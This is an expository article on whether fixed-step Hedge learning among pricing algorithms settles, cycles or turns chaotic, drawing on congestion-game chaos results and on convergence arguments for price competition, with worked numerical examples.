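# Can fixed-step Hedge learning cycle or turn chaotic among pricing algorithms, and what would that mean for predicting collusion?

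## The learning rule, the price games and what counts as collusion

In algorithmic pricing, software sets a seller's prices and revises them as sales come in. The practice is common in online retail. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to price about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon, and a report that by 2018 the average price there changed every ten minutes. Some of this software learns by trying prices, recording the profit and shifting towards prices that have been profitable.

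Suppose two shops sell similar goods and each hands its pricing to a learning program. Every round, both programs post a price, customers choose, and both programs adjust. The profit from any price depends on what the other shop charges, so each program's best price can change as the other program learns. The question is whether prices settle and, if so, where. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) opens with a similar story, in which two managers, neither aware of the other's program, see profits dip a little, then prices rise and settle at a more profitable level than before.

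Competition authorities worry about that outcome because prices are high and stay high. But learning rules do not always settle on stable prices. Bichler and colleagues list price cycles and chaotic price dynamics alongside collusion as possible results of automated pricing, and they add that there is no comprehensive theory for predicting which will occur.

### Hedge and its step size

Hedge is one of the simplest learning rules for which anyone has proved much. It also goes by the names multiplicative weights and exponential weights, and Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, traces it to work by Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997). A Hedge seller has a fixed menu of prices and attaches a probability to each. It draws its price from those probabilities. After the round it multiplies each probability by the exponential of the step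 size times that price's payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one:

new x(a) = x(a) · exp(η · u(a)) / Σ_b x(b) · exp(η · u(b))

Here x(a) is the probability of price a, u(a) is its payoff in the round just played, and η is the step size, which many papers call the learning rate.

An example with two sellers who have no costs shows how one update works. Each sells 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price) units per round and can charge only 0.40 or 0.80. If both charge 0.40, each earns 0.144. If both charge 0.80, each earns 0.192. If they charge different prices, the seller charging 0.40 earns 0.240 and the other sells nothing. Both start by choosing each price with probability 0.50, so charging 0.40 earns 0.192 on average and charging 0.80 earns 0.096. With η = 5, the update multiplies the weight on 0.40 by exp(0.96) ≈ 2.61 and the weight on 0.80 by exp(0.48)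 ≈ 1.62, which raises the probability of charging 0.40 from 0.50 to about 0.62. With η = 1 it would rise only to 0.52, and with η = 50 it would rise to 0.99.

A step size means little without the scale of the payoffs, because the rule uses only their product. Profits in the example run from 0 to 0.24, so a step of 5 there is equivalent to a step of 1.2 on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Notation also varies between papers. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the action's cost, which is Hedge with η = −ln(1 − ε). It also studies a variant that multiplies by (1 − ε × cost). The two rules share the same regret guarantees, but with a fixed step they can behave quite differently in the same game.

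Theory recommends small steps, and the reason lies in external regret, which is how much more the best single fixed price would have earned than the learner did. For k prices, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, Hartline's bound on expected regret per round comes to

εh + h · ln k / (εn)

where ε is a step size in different units (for small steps, about ηh). The first term is the cost of overreacting to noise and the second is the cost of learning slowly. Setting ε = √(ln k / n) balances them and gives a bound of 2h√(ln k / n), which goes to zero as the horizon n grows. If ε stays fixed while n grows, the second term vanishes and the first does not, so the guarantee stalls at εh. That is why the textbook seller either ties the step to a known horizon or shrinks it as the rounds go by.

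A real seller may not want to use the recommended step size. Repricing every ten minutes gives about 52,600 rounds in a year, and with 21 prices on the menu the formula recommends ε ≈ 0.0076. This keeps the bound on regret low, at about 1.5 per cent of h, but it makes learning slow. If one price earns a tenth of h more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other take some 2,900 rounds, or twenty days, to move from even to nine to one. With ε = 1 they take 32 rounds, a little over five hours. Demand and supply shift, as Bichler and colleagues point out in their overview, and sellers have to keep relearning. A shop in a seasonal market therefore has good reason to use a large fixed step.

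This is an argument about incentives and does not establish what software vendors do. Fixing the step is also only a partial remedy. Hedge adds up all past payoffs, so if one price has led for a thousand rounds, another must make up the whole accumulated difference to overtake it. A shrinking step makes this worse, because new payoffs then count for less than old ones.

### Three rules under one name

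The payoff u(a) in the formula can mean three different things, and results about one do not automatically hold for the others.

In the proofs of cycling and chaos, u(a) is the expected payoff of price a against the rival's current probabilities. The update involves no randomness, so the sellers' probabilities in one round exactly determine their probabilities in the next, and the market can be studied as a deterministic dynamical system. Palaiopanos and colleagues work in this setting. A real shop cannot see its rival's probabilities, but it might approximate the expected payoffs by testing many prices on many customers within a round.

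With full feedback, the seller uses realised payoffs instead. It learns what every price on its menu would have earned against the price the rival actually charged. The update is random because the rival's price is random.

With bandit feedback, the seller learns only the payoff from the price it chose. Exp3, the standard version of Hedge for this case, estimates a payoff for every price. For the chosen price, it divides the observed payoff by the probability with which the seller chose that price, and for all the others it uses zero. These estimates are correct on average over the seller's random choices, but a single one can be far off. Practical versions usually add a small chance of trying any price at random.

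Here is how far the three can diverge after one round of the two-price market, starting from even odds with η = 5 and no extra exploration:

| Version | What happened in the round | New probability of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | Rival mixes evenly | 0.62 |
| Full feedback | Rival charged 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Full feedback | Rival charged 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Bandit feedback | Both charged 0.40 | 0.81 |
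| Bandit feedback | Seller 0.40, rival 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Bandit feedback | Seller 0.80, rival 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Bandit feedback | Both charged 0.80 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the bandit seller shifts sharply towards 0.80 because it cannot see that 0.40 would have earned more. With small steps, such errors average out over many rounds, and the random versions stay close to the deterministic map for a long time. With the large fixed steps that produce cycles and chaos, this may not happen. A proof that the map is chaotic therefore doesn't establish that prices are chaotic among shops that see only their own sales. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) argues that bandit feedback is the natural model for such shops.

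### The price games

Nearly all the work on this question uses some form of Bertrand competition, in which all sellers set their prices at the same time and each earns its price minus its unit cost on every unit it sells. The versions differ in how customers respond to those prices.

Under all-or-nothing demand, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and sellers who tie for cheapest share them equally. Total sales fall linearly as the lowest price rises. A seller can win the whole market by undercutting its rivals by the smallest possible amount, so competition is harsher than in the other two models.

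Under linear demand, which the two-price example used, sales change more gradually with price. A seller sells less as its own price rises and more as its rivals' average price rises, and its own price has the larger effect.

Under logit demand customers spread themselves across the sellers and an outside option of buying from none of them. Seller i's share is

exp((q_i − p_i)/μ) / [exp(q_0/μ) + Σ_j exp((q_j − p_j)/μ)]

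where q is quality, p is price, q_0 is the appeal of the outside option, and μ measures how different the products are. As μ approaches zero the products become perfect substitutes.

Two benchmark prices anchor each game. The Nash price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. Both are easy to find in the linear market above if the sellers may charge any price. A seller's best reply to a rival's price r is (0.48 + 0.6r)/1.8, and the price that is a best reply to itself is 0.40. If the two moved together at a common price p they would each earn p(0.48 − 0.3p), which peaks at 0.80. Bichler and colleagues use this duopoly as one of their test markets, along with two others, each with a menu of 21 evenly spaced prices:

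| Demand | Unit cost | Nash price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.90 |

The true Nash price in the first market is zero, which equals cost; 0.05 is just the lowest price on that menu. In the other two markets, sellers keep a margin over cost even when they compete. So a price well above cost is not evidence of collusion unless we also know the demand.

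The collusion index puts different markets on one scale. For prices it is (price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price), so 0 is the Nash level and 1 the joint monopoly. A price of 0.60 in the linear market scores 0.5, as does 1.70 in the logit market. The same formula applied to total profit gives a second index, which can differ from the first. If both sellers in the linear market charge 0.60, each earns 0.180, compared with 0.144 at Nash and 0.192 at monopoly, so the profit index is 0.75. Sellers capture most of the available gain well before they reach the monopoly price. Bichler and colleagues, who call these the price- and profit-competition indices, acknowledge that the joint monopoly is not the only sensible choice for the top of the scale.

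### Settling, cycling, chaos

Prices settle when the probabilities approach fixed values and stay near them. In a limit cycle, the probabilities repeat the same sequence of states, and nearby paths converge to it. Palaiopanos and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each want the less crowded of two roads. Both start on the same road, see that the other is empty, and switch. They meet again on the second road and switch back. Each responds sensibly to the last round, but they respond at the same time and too strongly. A large fixed step can make Hedge overreact in the same way.

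The proofs use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos. A map is chaotic in this sense if it has cycles of every length and also uncountably many starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close to one another and separating again, without ever settling into a cycle. The definition requires only that such paths exist, so a typical starting point need not lie on one.

All of this concerns current play, meaning the probabilities in use now. The time average, taken over all rounds so far, can settle while current play does not. Suppose both sellers in the linear market alternated for ever between 0.30 and 0.50. Their average price would approach 0.40, the Nash price, which neither of them ever charges. Averages can mislead about profit too. Sellers who alternated together between 0.40 and 0.80 would average 0.60 and score 0.5 on both indices, whereas a steady 0.60 scores 0.75 on profit.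 (This is arithmetic only: two Hedge sellers with those two prices would not alternate, because 0.40 earns more whatever the rival does.)

Bichler and colleagues use "time-average convergence" in a stricter sense, to mean that the share of rounds in which sellers charge prices from a given set tends to one. The sellers who alternate between 0.30 and 0.50 never charge the Nash price, so they don't converge to it in this sense.

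### Two meanings of collusion

Harrington says firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme". Each firm can expect its rivals to keep their prices up if it does the same, and to retaliate if it undercuts them. In the simplest such strategy, a firm charges the high price as long as every firm has always done so, and switches permanently to the competitive price if any firm has not. High prices alone are not collusion under this definition, since a government price floor or one seller's mistake can also produce them.

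The linear market shows why the threat is needed. When both sellers charge 0.80, one can cut its price to 0.55 and earn 0.256 in that round instead of 0.192. If the rival then reverts to 0.40 permanently, the undercutter's profit drops to 0.144 per round, and two such rounds more than cancel the gain.

The other definition depends only on the outcome. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada and co-authors define algorithmic collusion as persistent supra-competitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so. The reasoning is that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produces them. Bichler and colleagues use this outcome-based definition themselves.

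Prices can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) study sellers who use Q-learning, a rule that estimates the long-run value of each price given what everyone charged last time. They prove that such sellers can lock in a high price without punishing each other, because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Following Calvano and co-authors, they call this spurious collusion and reserve "genuine" for high prices that a reward-punishment scheme sustains.

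Plain Hedge cannot collude in Harrington's sense, at least not by any explicit strategy. Its menu consists of prices, and it has no way to express "charge 0.80 unless the rival undercut me last round". Hartline makes the same point about tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a rival's last move: an algorithm that does not take the last round of play as an input cannot learn it. Hedge does respond to rivals, but only through payoffs. In the full-feedback rows of the first table, a rival's low price moves the seller to 0.40 with probability 0.67, and a rival's high price moves it there with probability 0.56. An outsider might take the sharper move for retaliation. Yet the rival who kept its price high got a move downwards as well, so there is no reward in the scheme. (A designer could get round this by filling the menu with whole strategies, tit-for-tat among them, and letting Hedge choose between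 those. That is a different algorithm in all but name.)

For Hedge sellers, then, the relevant question is the outcome-based one, but the word "persistent" is ambiguous when prices cycle. A price that stays at 0.60 is plainly persistent. If the price alternates between 0.40 and 0.80, consumers pay more than the Nash price on average, year after year, but the price returns to the Nash level every second round. The definition leaves unclear whether the high average or the regular return to Nash should count.

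## Proofs that a fixed step size can produce cycles and chaos

Congestion games are among the settings where learning most easily reaches an equilibrium. Agents choose between shared resources, such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends on how many of them use it. Every such game has a potential function, a single number that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own cost whenever that agent alone switches. If agents switch one at a time, each lowering its own cost, the potential falls with every switch, so they must end in an equilibrium. Under Hedge, however, all the agents adjust at once. Palaiopanos and colleagues showed that, with a large fixed step size, this can keep play from settling even in the smallest congestion games.

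### Two drivers and two roads

Two drivers choose between two identical roads every day. A road costs each driver on it half the number of drivers there, so 0.5 for a driver alone and 1 when both turn up. Suppose both take road 1 with the same probability x. Each then expects road 1 to cost (1 + x)/2 and road 2 to cost (2 − x)/2, a difference of x − 0.5. Under Hedge with step size η, where a cost counts as a negative payoff, the odds on road 1 change as follows:

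x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · exp(−η(x − 0.5))

Roads that differ from each other lead to the same equation with other constants. If costs rise linearly with traffic, the difference in cost is k(x − b), where b is the probability at which both roads cost the same and k measures how steeply the difference grows. Writing a for ηk and solving for x′ gives

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b)))

As long as the drivers share the same probability, this one-dimensional map fully describes their behavior. At x = b neither road is better, so the probability stays the same and b is a Nash equilibrium. The number a acts as an effective step size and equals η for the identical roads.

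Whether play can settle at b depends on what happens to a small deviation. Let x = b + d. The update lowers the log odds (the logarithm of x/(1 − x)) by a·d, and near b a small change in the log odds moves the probability by b(1 − b) times as much. The next deviation is therefore about

d − a·b(1 − b)·d = (1 − a·b(1 − b)) · d

The factor 1 − a·b(1 − b) is the slope of the map at the equilibrium. Deviations shrink if the slope is between −1 and 1, but if it is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The slope falls below −1 when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for b = 0.5, about 9.5 for b = 0.7 and about 22 for b = 0.9.

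Palaiopanos and colleagues set ε = 1 − e^(−10), which is a step size of 10. The slope at 0.5 is then −1.5, so a small deviation switches sides and grows by half every round. It stops growing when x alternates between two values, s and 1 − s. Putting these into the map gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = 5(s − 0.5), whose solution below 0.5 is s ≈ 0.145. Both drivers then take road 1 with probability 0.855 in one round and 0.145 in the next. They prove that almost every shared starting probability leads to this cycle, except for a set of measure zero whose paths land exactly on 0.5.

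The table follows the drivers from a shared starting probability of 0.40. Its last column uses the linear update, which multiplies each probability by (1 − ε × cost) instead of Hedge's (1 − ε)^cost.

| Round | Hedge, step 5 | Hedge, step 10 | Linear update, ε = 1 − e^(−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
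| 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

### Why a small change of formula matters

For small ε the two formulas give nearly the same result. With ε = 0.01 and a cost of 0.75, both multiply the probability by about 0.9925. The results differ when ε is close to 1. At the high point of the cycle, x = 0.855, road 1 costs 0.9275, road 2 costs 0.5725, and the odds on road 1 are 5.9 to one. The linear update multiplies the odds on road 2 by 5.9, which makes the two roads equally likely. Hedge multiplies them by e^3.55, or about 35, which makes the odds 5.9 to one in favour of road 2.

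The linear rule cannot overshoot like that because its multiplier has to stay positive, which means that ε times the cost must stay below 1. In this game the restriction keeps the rule's effective step near the equilibrium below 4, half of what instability requires. An exponential is positive whatever the step size, so Hedge has no such ceiling. (That the linear rule reaches 0.50 in a single round is a peculiarity of these costs. In other games it takes longer.)

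Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the linear update converges in every congestion game, with any number of agents and resources, even if each agent has its own ε. They showed that a constant minus the expected potential is a polynomial in the agents' probabilities with no negative coefficients. Baum and Eagon had proved in 1967 that multiplying each variable by such a polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, then rescaling, always increases the polynomial. Here that derivative is 1/ε minus the strategy's expected cost, so Baum and Eagon's update is the linear update. The expected potential therefore falls every round until play stops changing. If the rest points are isolated and every strategy starts with positive probability, play ends at a Nash equilibrium. In the two-road game the expected potential is 1.5 − x(1 − x). Its value at the shared equilibrium is 1.25, but the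 Hedge cycle keeps it at about 1.38 indefinitely.

The same thing happens with other learning rules. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares exponential weights with a biological selection model and a model in which agents imitate one another. All three have the same limit as the steps become very small, but with larger steps they can behave very differently, even in symmetric two-player, two-action games. So to predict whether a program that "uses multiplicative weights" will settle, one also needs to know its exact formula and step size.

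### Unequal roads and the period-three argument

To get chaos, Palaiopanos and colleagues raised the cost of road 2 and increased the step size to 40. Road 1 now costs a quarter of its load, and road 2 costs 1.4 times as much for the same load. The difference in cost is 0.6(x − 0.75), so the map has b = 0.75 and a = 24, which is well above the threshold of 10.7.

The map also has a path that repeats every three rounds. A path that starts at 0.40 is down to about 0.24 after three rounds, while one that starts at 0.50 is up to about 0.997. Because the map is continuous, some starting point in between returns exactly to itself after three rounds. That point isn't an equilibrium, because the only equilibrium strictly between 0 and 1 is 0.75. Solving numerically gives a cycle of roughly 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83.

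Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval into itself is chaotic in their sense if it has a three-round cycle. In this example, L is the interval from 0.42 to 0.83, and R is the interval from 0.83 to 0.9995. The map sends the ends of L to 0.9995 and 0.42, so the image of L covers both intervals. It sends the ends of R to 0.42 and 0.83, so the image of R covers L. For any sequence of Ls and Rs without two Rs in a row, there is therefore a starting probability whose path visits the intervals in that order. Repeating one R and four Ls gives a five-round cycle, and other lengths work the same way. Uncountably many sequences never repeat, and these produce the irregular paths.

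The three-round cycle would not show up in a simulation, because a small deviation from it grows more than elevenfold every three rounds. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* that the same map can have both a stable cycle and chaotic behaviour, in which case the starting point determines which one appears.

The 2017 results have a more serious limitation, which Palaiopanos and colleagues acknowledge: both drivers must start with the same probability. They left open whether irregular paths exist from more general starting points. Working through the identical-roads game by hand suggests that this restriction matters a great deal. Suppose one driver starts at 0.40 and the other at 0.41, with a step size of 10. After three rounds their probabilities of taking road 1 are 0.59 and 0.86, and after five they are 0.004 and 0.996.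 Each driver then has a road to itself, which is also an equilibrium and is less congested for both. This happens because, near the even split, a deviation the drivers share grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, while a difference between them grows by a factor of 3.5. For a pair of agents, then, the two-round cycle does solve the equations, but the slightest difference between the agents would end it.

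### Crowds

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) removed most of this fragility by replacing the two drivers with a crowd so large that no single driver affects the traffic. Everyone faces the same two costs, so Hedge shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount, and small initial differences between drivers cannot grow. The variable x is now the share of the crowd on road 1. Let N be the total amount of traffic, and let the costs of the two roads be αNx and βN(1 − x), with α + β = 1. The difference in cost is N(x − β), which gives the same map as before, with b = β and a = ηN.

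With equal roads, Chotibut and colleagues proved that play converges to the even split from every mixed start when a is at most 8. Above 8, a two-round cycle attracts all but countably many starting points. With unequal roads, the behaviour becomes steadily more complicated as a increases. For b = 0.7 the equilibrium is stable up to about 9.5. At a = 11 the share on road 1 alternates between roughly 0.90 and 0.50. Near 12.9 that cycle loses its stability in the same way as the equilibrium did, and a four-round cycle replaces it. Further doublings follow, and then chaos. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for every b other than 0.5 there is a value of a beyond which the map has a three-round cycle and is therefore chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense. (The share on road 1 still averages exactly b in the long run.)

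Equal roads never produce chaos because they are symmetric. Over a two-round cycle, a small deviation is multiplied by the product of 1 − a·x(1 − x) at the cycle's two points, and the cycle's period doubles when this product reaches −1. When b = 0.5, the two points mirror each other, so the factors are equal and their product is a square, which cannot be negative. The even split is therefore the only equilibrium that never leads to chaos, although it is also the easiest to destabilise.

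Chotibut and colleagues also measured how unpredictable the chaos makes play. Suppose an observer records only one of three things each day: road 1 was overused, road 2 was overused, or traffic was close to equilibrium. In the chaotic regime, the number of different records that can occur grows exponentially with the number of days. If play settled at equilibrium, every record would eventually read "close to equilibrium" each day from then on.

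More traffic acts like a larger step because a = ηN. Each driver's rule stays the same, but the cost difference it responds to grows in proportion to N, and all the drivers respond together. With a step size of 0.01 and equal roads, the even split is stable up to N = 800 and unstable beyond that. Enough traffic destabilises play at any fixed step size, however small. Chotibut and colleagues extended the results to any number of roads, to polynomial costs, and to large but finite numbers of drivers. Shrinking the step size over time doesn't necessarily restore stability, because traffic that grows fast enough can cancel the effect.

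The effect of adding drivers depends on how costs are scaled. If every driver divided its costs by the largest possible cost, N would drop out and adding drivers would change nothing. The supplement to *The route to chaos in routing games* agrees that dividing costs by M and raising the step to match leaves every path unchanged, but argues that drivers don't behave as if they scaled costs by the maximum. A driver who is twenty minutes late in New York doesn't know the worst delay the city could produce, and one who did divide by it would hardly react to traffic at all. The same driver would also react less to the same delay after moving to a bigger city.

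The supplement also calculates how long the usual regret guarantee takes to become useful in a large game. With ten roads, costs that rise with the fourth power of traffic, and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an initial loss equal to about 2.3 million days of equilibrium costs. The argument is reasonable for commuters, but it applies to other settings only where adding participants increases the payoff differences each one faces.

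### How large the steps have to be

A step size of 8 is enormous by the standards of regret theory. On payoffs that run from 0 to 1, it multiplies the odds between two actions by e^8, or about 3,000, when their payoffs differ by the full range. For 21 actions and 250,000 rounds, a common textbook formula, √(8 ln k/n), recommends a step of about 0.01, which would change the same odds by one per cent. (The simpler formula √(ln k/n) gives 0.0035.)

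The comparison exaggerates a little, because costs in the two-driver game run only from 0.5 to 1. At the threshold, the largest possible difference in cost multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55. The crowd game with equal roads gives the same figure for every N. So on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the threshold is a step size of 4. A seasonal shop with a step size of 1 would still be at a quarter of that threshold.

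Some evidence suggests that people learn with large steps. According to the supplement to *The route to chaos in routing games*, in at least one experimental test of a broader learning model, the fitted model closely matches Hedge with a step size of 14.83. That number can't be compared directly with 8 without knowing the experiment's payoff scale. It also describes people playing games in a laboratory, whom programmers have no reason to copy when they set a parameter. Large steps are therefore possible, but this evidence doesn't establish that they are common in software.

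### Forgetting, unequal learners and fear of rare events

Real learners often give old results less weight. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, which appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, added a forgetting rate σ to the crowd model. Each round, the log odds shrink by the fraction σ before the new costs enter:

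new log odds = (1 − σ) · old log odds − a(x − b)

Setting σ = 0 gives Hedge, and σ = 1 gives a learner that uses only the last round. When a is large enough, almost every path ends in a two-round cycle if b is between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and there is chaos if b is outside that range. With σ = 0.5, the range is one third to two thirds. So a game with b = 0.4, which becomes chaotic under plain Hedge, never shows anything more complex than a two-round cycle in the paper's simulations when σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.25, the same game still becomes chaotic, but at a much larger a.

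A rough explanation is that plain Hedge keeps a running total of all past differences in cost, and this total stays bounded only if the share on road 1 averages b. When a is very large, nearly everyone is on the same road each day. Simple alternation then gives an average share of about 0.5, so the total can't stay bounded if b is 0.4. Forgetting lets old imbalances fade, so alternation can persist even when the average share isn't b.

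Forgetting makes play more regular but less stable. According to Bielawski and colleagues' results, play with equal roads loses stability at a = 4(2 − σ), which falls from 8 with full memory to 6 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 1. Under plain Hedge, a sufficiently lopsided game is stable at any given a, but with any forgetting, there is a value of a above which every game in the family is unstable. Forgetting also moves the rest point from b to somewhere between b and 0.5. Forgetting can therefore turn chaos into a predictable cycle, but it can also start a cycle where plain Hedge would have settled.

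Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) showed in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that differences between learners need not break up the synchronised overreaction. Drivers in this model start from different beliefs and learn at different speeds, so each type has its own a. Bielawski and colleagues prove in the preprint that play converges if every type's a is below 8, and that it becomes chaotic if b differs from 0.5 and every type's a is large enough. There is no longer a single equilibrium, because any mixture of habits that puts a share b of the crowd on road 1 is an equilibrium. When learning is slow, the starting beliefs determine which mixture emerges. In one simulation with 999 types, whose values of a run from 6 to 42, the types' choices still change irregularly from one round to the next after 20,000 rounds.

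These theorems don't cover a few aggressive learners among many slow ones, but the paper's equations show when such a mix is stable near an equilibrium. A small disturbance dies out if the average of a·x(1 − x) over the crowd is below 2, where x is each type's own probability. Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, an average a below 8 is enough. For example, if a tenth of the drivers have a = 40 and the rest have a = 1, the average a is 4.9 and a small disturbance fades, although the fast learners alone could not settle at an even split.

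Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, gave the drivers a shared fear of rare disasters on road 1. Each round, their estimate of the risk moves a fraction of the way towards a signal that rises with traffic, and the feared loss is added to the road's cost. The state now has two parts, the share on road 1 and the estimated risk, which allows behaviour that the one-dimensional map rules out. The two can move around a closed loop without ever repeating exactly. A stable equilibrium can also coexist with cycles and with chaos, so a system that recovers from small shocks may never return after a large one. In the crowd model without fear, checking small disturbances is enough, because a stable equilibrium attracts every path that starts with both roads in use. At very large steps, the behaviour with fear becomes periodic again, whereas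 plain Hedge on unequal roads stays chaotic.

### Other games

Learning can also fail to settle for reasons other than oversized steps. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in a model of two players learning rock-paper-scissors. The model runs in continuous time, so it has no steps to overshoot. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, a later study of the same game, reports limit cycles and chaotic attractors even when the players forget, with chaos typically appearing as one player's rate of forgetting falls.

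In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a fixed step can drive Hedge away from equilibrium however small the step is. Matching pennies is an example. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both players show each side half the time. Near that point, each round of Hedge multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every η. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 rounds. The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards because one keeps adjusting to match the other, who keeps adjusting to differ.

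The number of players also affects whether learning converges. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with randomly drawn payoffs and a very large number of actions. The range of learning parameters for which play converged to a stable point shrank towards zero as the number of players grew. Price games are much less random, because a seller's profit depends on its rivals' prices in a regular way, and in some markets that regularity is enough to make Hedge converge at any step size.

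## Price games in which Hedge settles whatever the step size

Hedge overshoots in the road games because every driver who moves to a road makes it worse for the others. In standard price competition, by contrast, when one seller raises its price, some of its customers switch to other sellers, and a seller with more customers gains more from raising its own price. Economists call the sellers' prices strategic complements and the drivers' choices strategic substitutes.

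In the two-price linear market, charging 0.40 earns 0.144 more than charging 0.80 if the rival charges 0.40, and 0.048 more if the rival charges 0.80. The rival's price therefore affects how fast a Hedge seller moves towards 0.40, but not the direction. Each round multiplies the odds on 0.40 by at least exp(0.048η), so the odds always rise and cannot cycle. A larger step size η makes them rise faster.

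That market is unusually simple because 0.40 is the better price whatever the rival charges. When sellers have more prices to choose from, the best one depends on the rival's price. But some prices are still bad whatever the rival charges, and once both sellers have dropped those, other prices become bad against all the rival's remaining prices.

### Why Hedge drops prices that trail on average

Suppose a Hedge seller with full feedback starts with equal probabilities. After t rounds the probability of each price is proportional to the exponential of η times that price's total payoff. If the average payoff of price a trails that of price b by g, their totals differ by tg, and so

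x(a) = x(b) · exp(−ηtg) ≤ exp(−ηtg)

because x(b) is at most 1. (Unequal starting probabilities only multiply the right-hand side by a constant.) The proof assumes nothing about how the rival behaves. It also works when the seller uses expected payoffs, as in the deterministic version of the rule.

When the gap g is (ln t)/(ηt), the bound equals 1/t, so any price that trails by more than this gap has a probability below 1/t. Bichler and colleagues define an algorithm as mean-based if there is a tolerance that shrinks to zero over time, such that any price trailing another by more than the tolerance has a probability no larger than the tolerance. Fixed-step Hedge meets this definition with the larger of (ln t)/(ηt) and 1/t as the tolerance, since both go to zero as t grows. After 1,000 rounds, the tolerance is about 0.007 for η = 1 and 0.0014 for η = 5.

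Fixed-step Hedge is mean-based for every η, even though its regret guarantee stays above zero. With a shrinking step, a rule can have low regret without being mean-based. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, point out that multiplicative weights stops being mean-based when the step falls in proportion to 1/√t. Suppose price a earns 1 more than price b in each of the first 1,000 rounds and 1 less in each of the next 2,000. On average, a now trails by a third. But if each round's payoffs are weighted by that round's step, the early rounds count for more, and the odds still favour a by more than a million to one.

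The cycles in the road games are consistent with this. Both roads perform equally well on average over the two-round cycle, so Hedge does not drop either one.

### Working through the linear duopoly

In the linear duopoly, the best reply to a rival's price r is (0.48 + 0.6r)/1.8, so best replies run from 0.267 to 0.600 if the rival may charge anything from 0 to 1. A price outside that range always earns less than the nearer end of the range, so a seller who learns from payoffs should end up pricing within it. If both sellers do, their best replies run only from 0.356 to 0.467. Repeating this step brings each end of the range to a third of its previous distance from 0.40.

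| Deletions | Surviving prices if any price is possible | Surviving prices on the 21-price menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | all 21 |
| 1 | 0.267 to 0.600 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.356 to 0.467 | 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.385 to 0.422 | 0.40 |

On the menu, 0.25 survives the first deletion because it is the closest available price to 0.267. (The linear formula gives negative sales for some lopsided pairs of prices. Cutting sales off at zero delays one of the deletions but leaves the same final price.)

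Someone who knew the demand formula could do these deletions on paper, but Hedge sellers reach the same result without knowing the formula. At first, prices above 0.60 fall behind in average profit whatever the rival does, so their probabilities shrink towards zero. After enough rounds, almost all of the rival's past prices lie between 0.25 and 0.60. Against those prices, 0.50 also falls behind, and its probability starts to shrink too.

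With linear demand we can also see exactly why the step size does no harm. Let r̄ be the rival's average price so far. The average payoff of price p is then p(0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r̄), and completing the square shows that Hedge gives p a probability proportional to

exp(−0.9ηt · (p − B)²), where B = (0.48 + 0.6r̄)/1.8

So the probabilities form a bell curve around B, the best reply to the rival's average price r̄. A larger η narrows the curve but does not move its centre for a given r̄. The centre also moves gradually, because after t rounds, one more round changes r̄ by at most about 1/t, and B moves a third as far.

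Drivers using Hedge also respond to an average. But each driver has only two roads, and the best reply switches from one to the other when the average crosses the balance point even slightly.

The next table gives the approximate probability that a seller charges 0.40 on the 21-price menu. Both sellers use expected payoffs and start with equal probabilities.

| Step size | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
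|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a step of 50, which is far beyond anything regret theory would recommend, prices settle sooner than with a step of 1.

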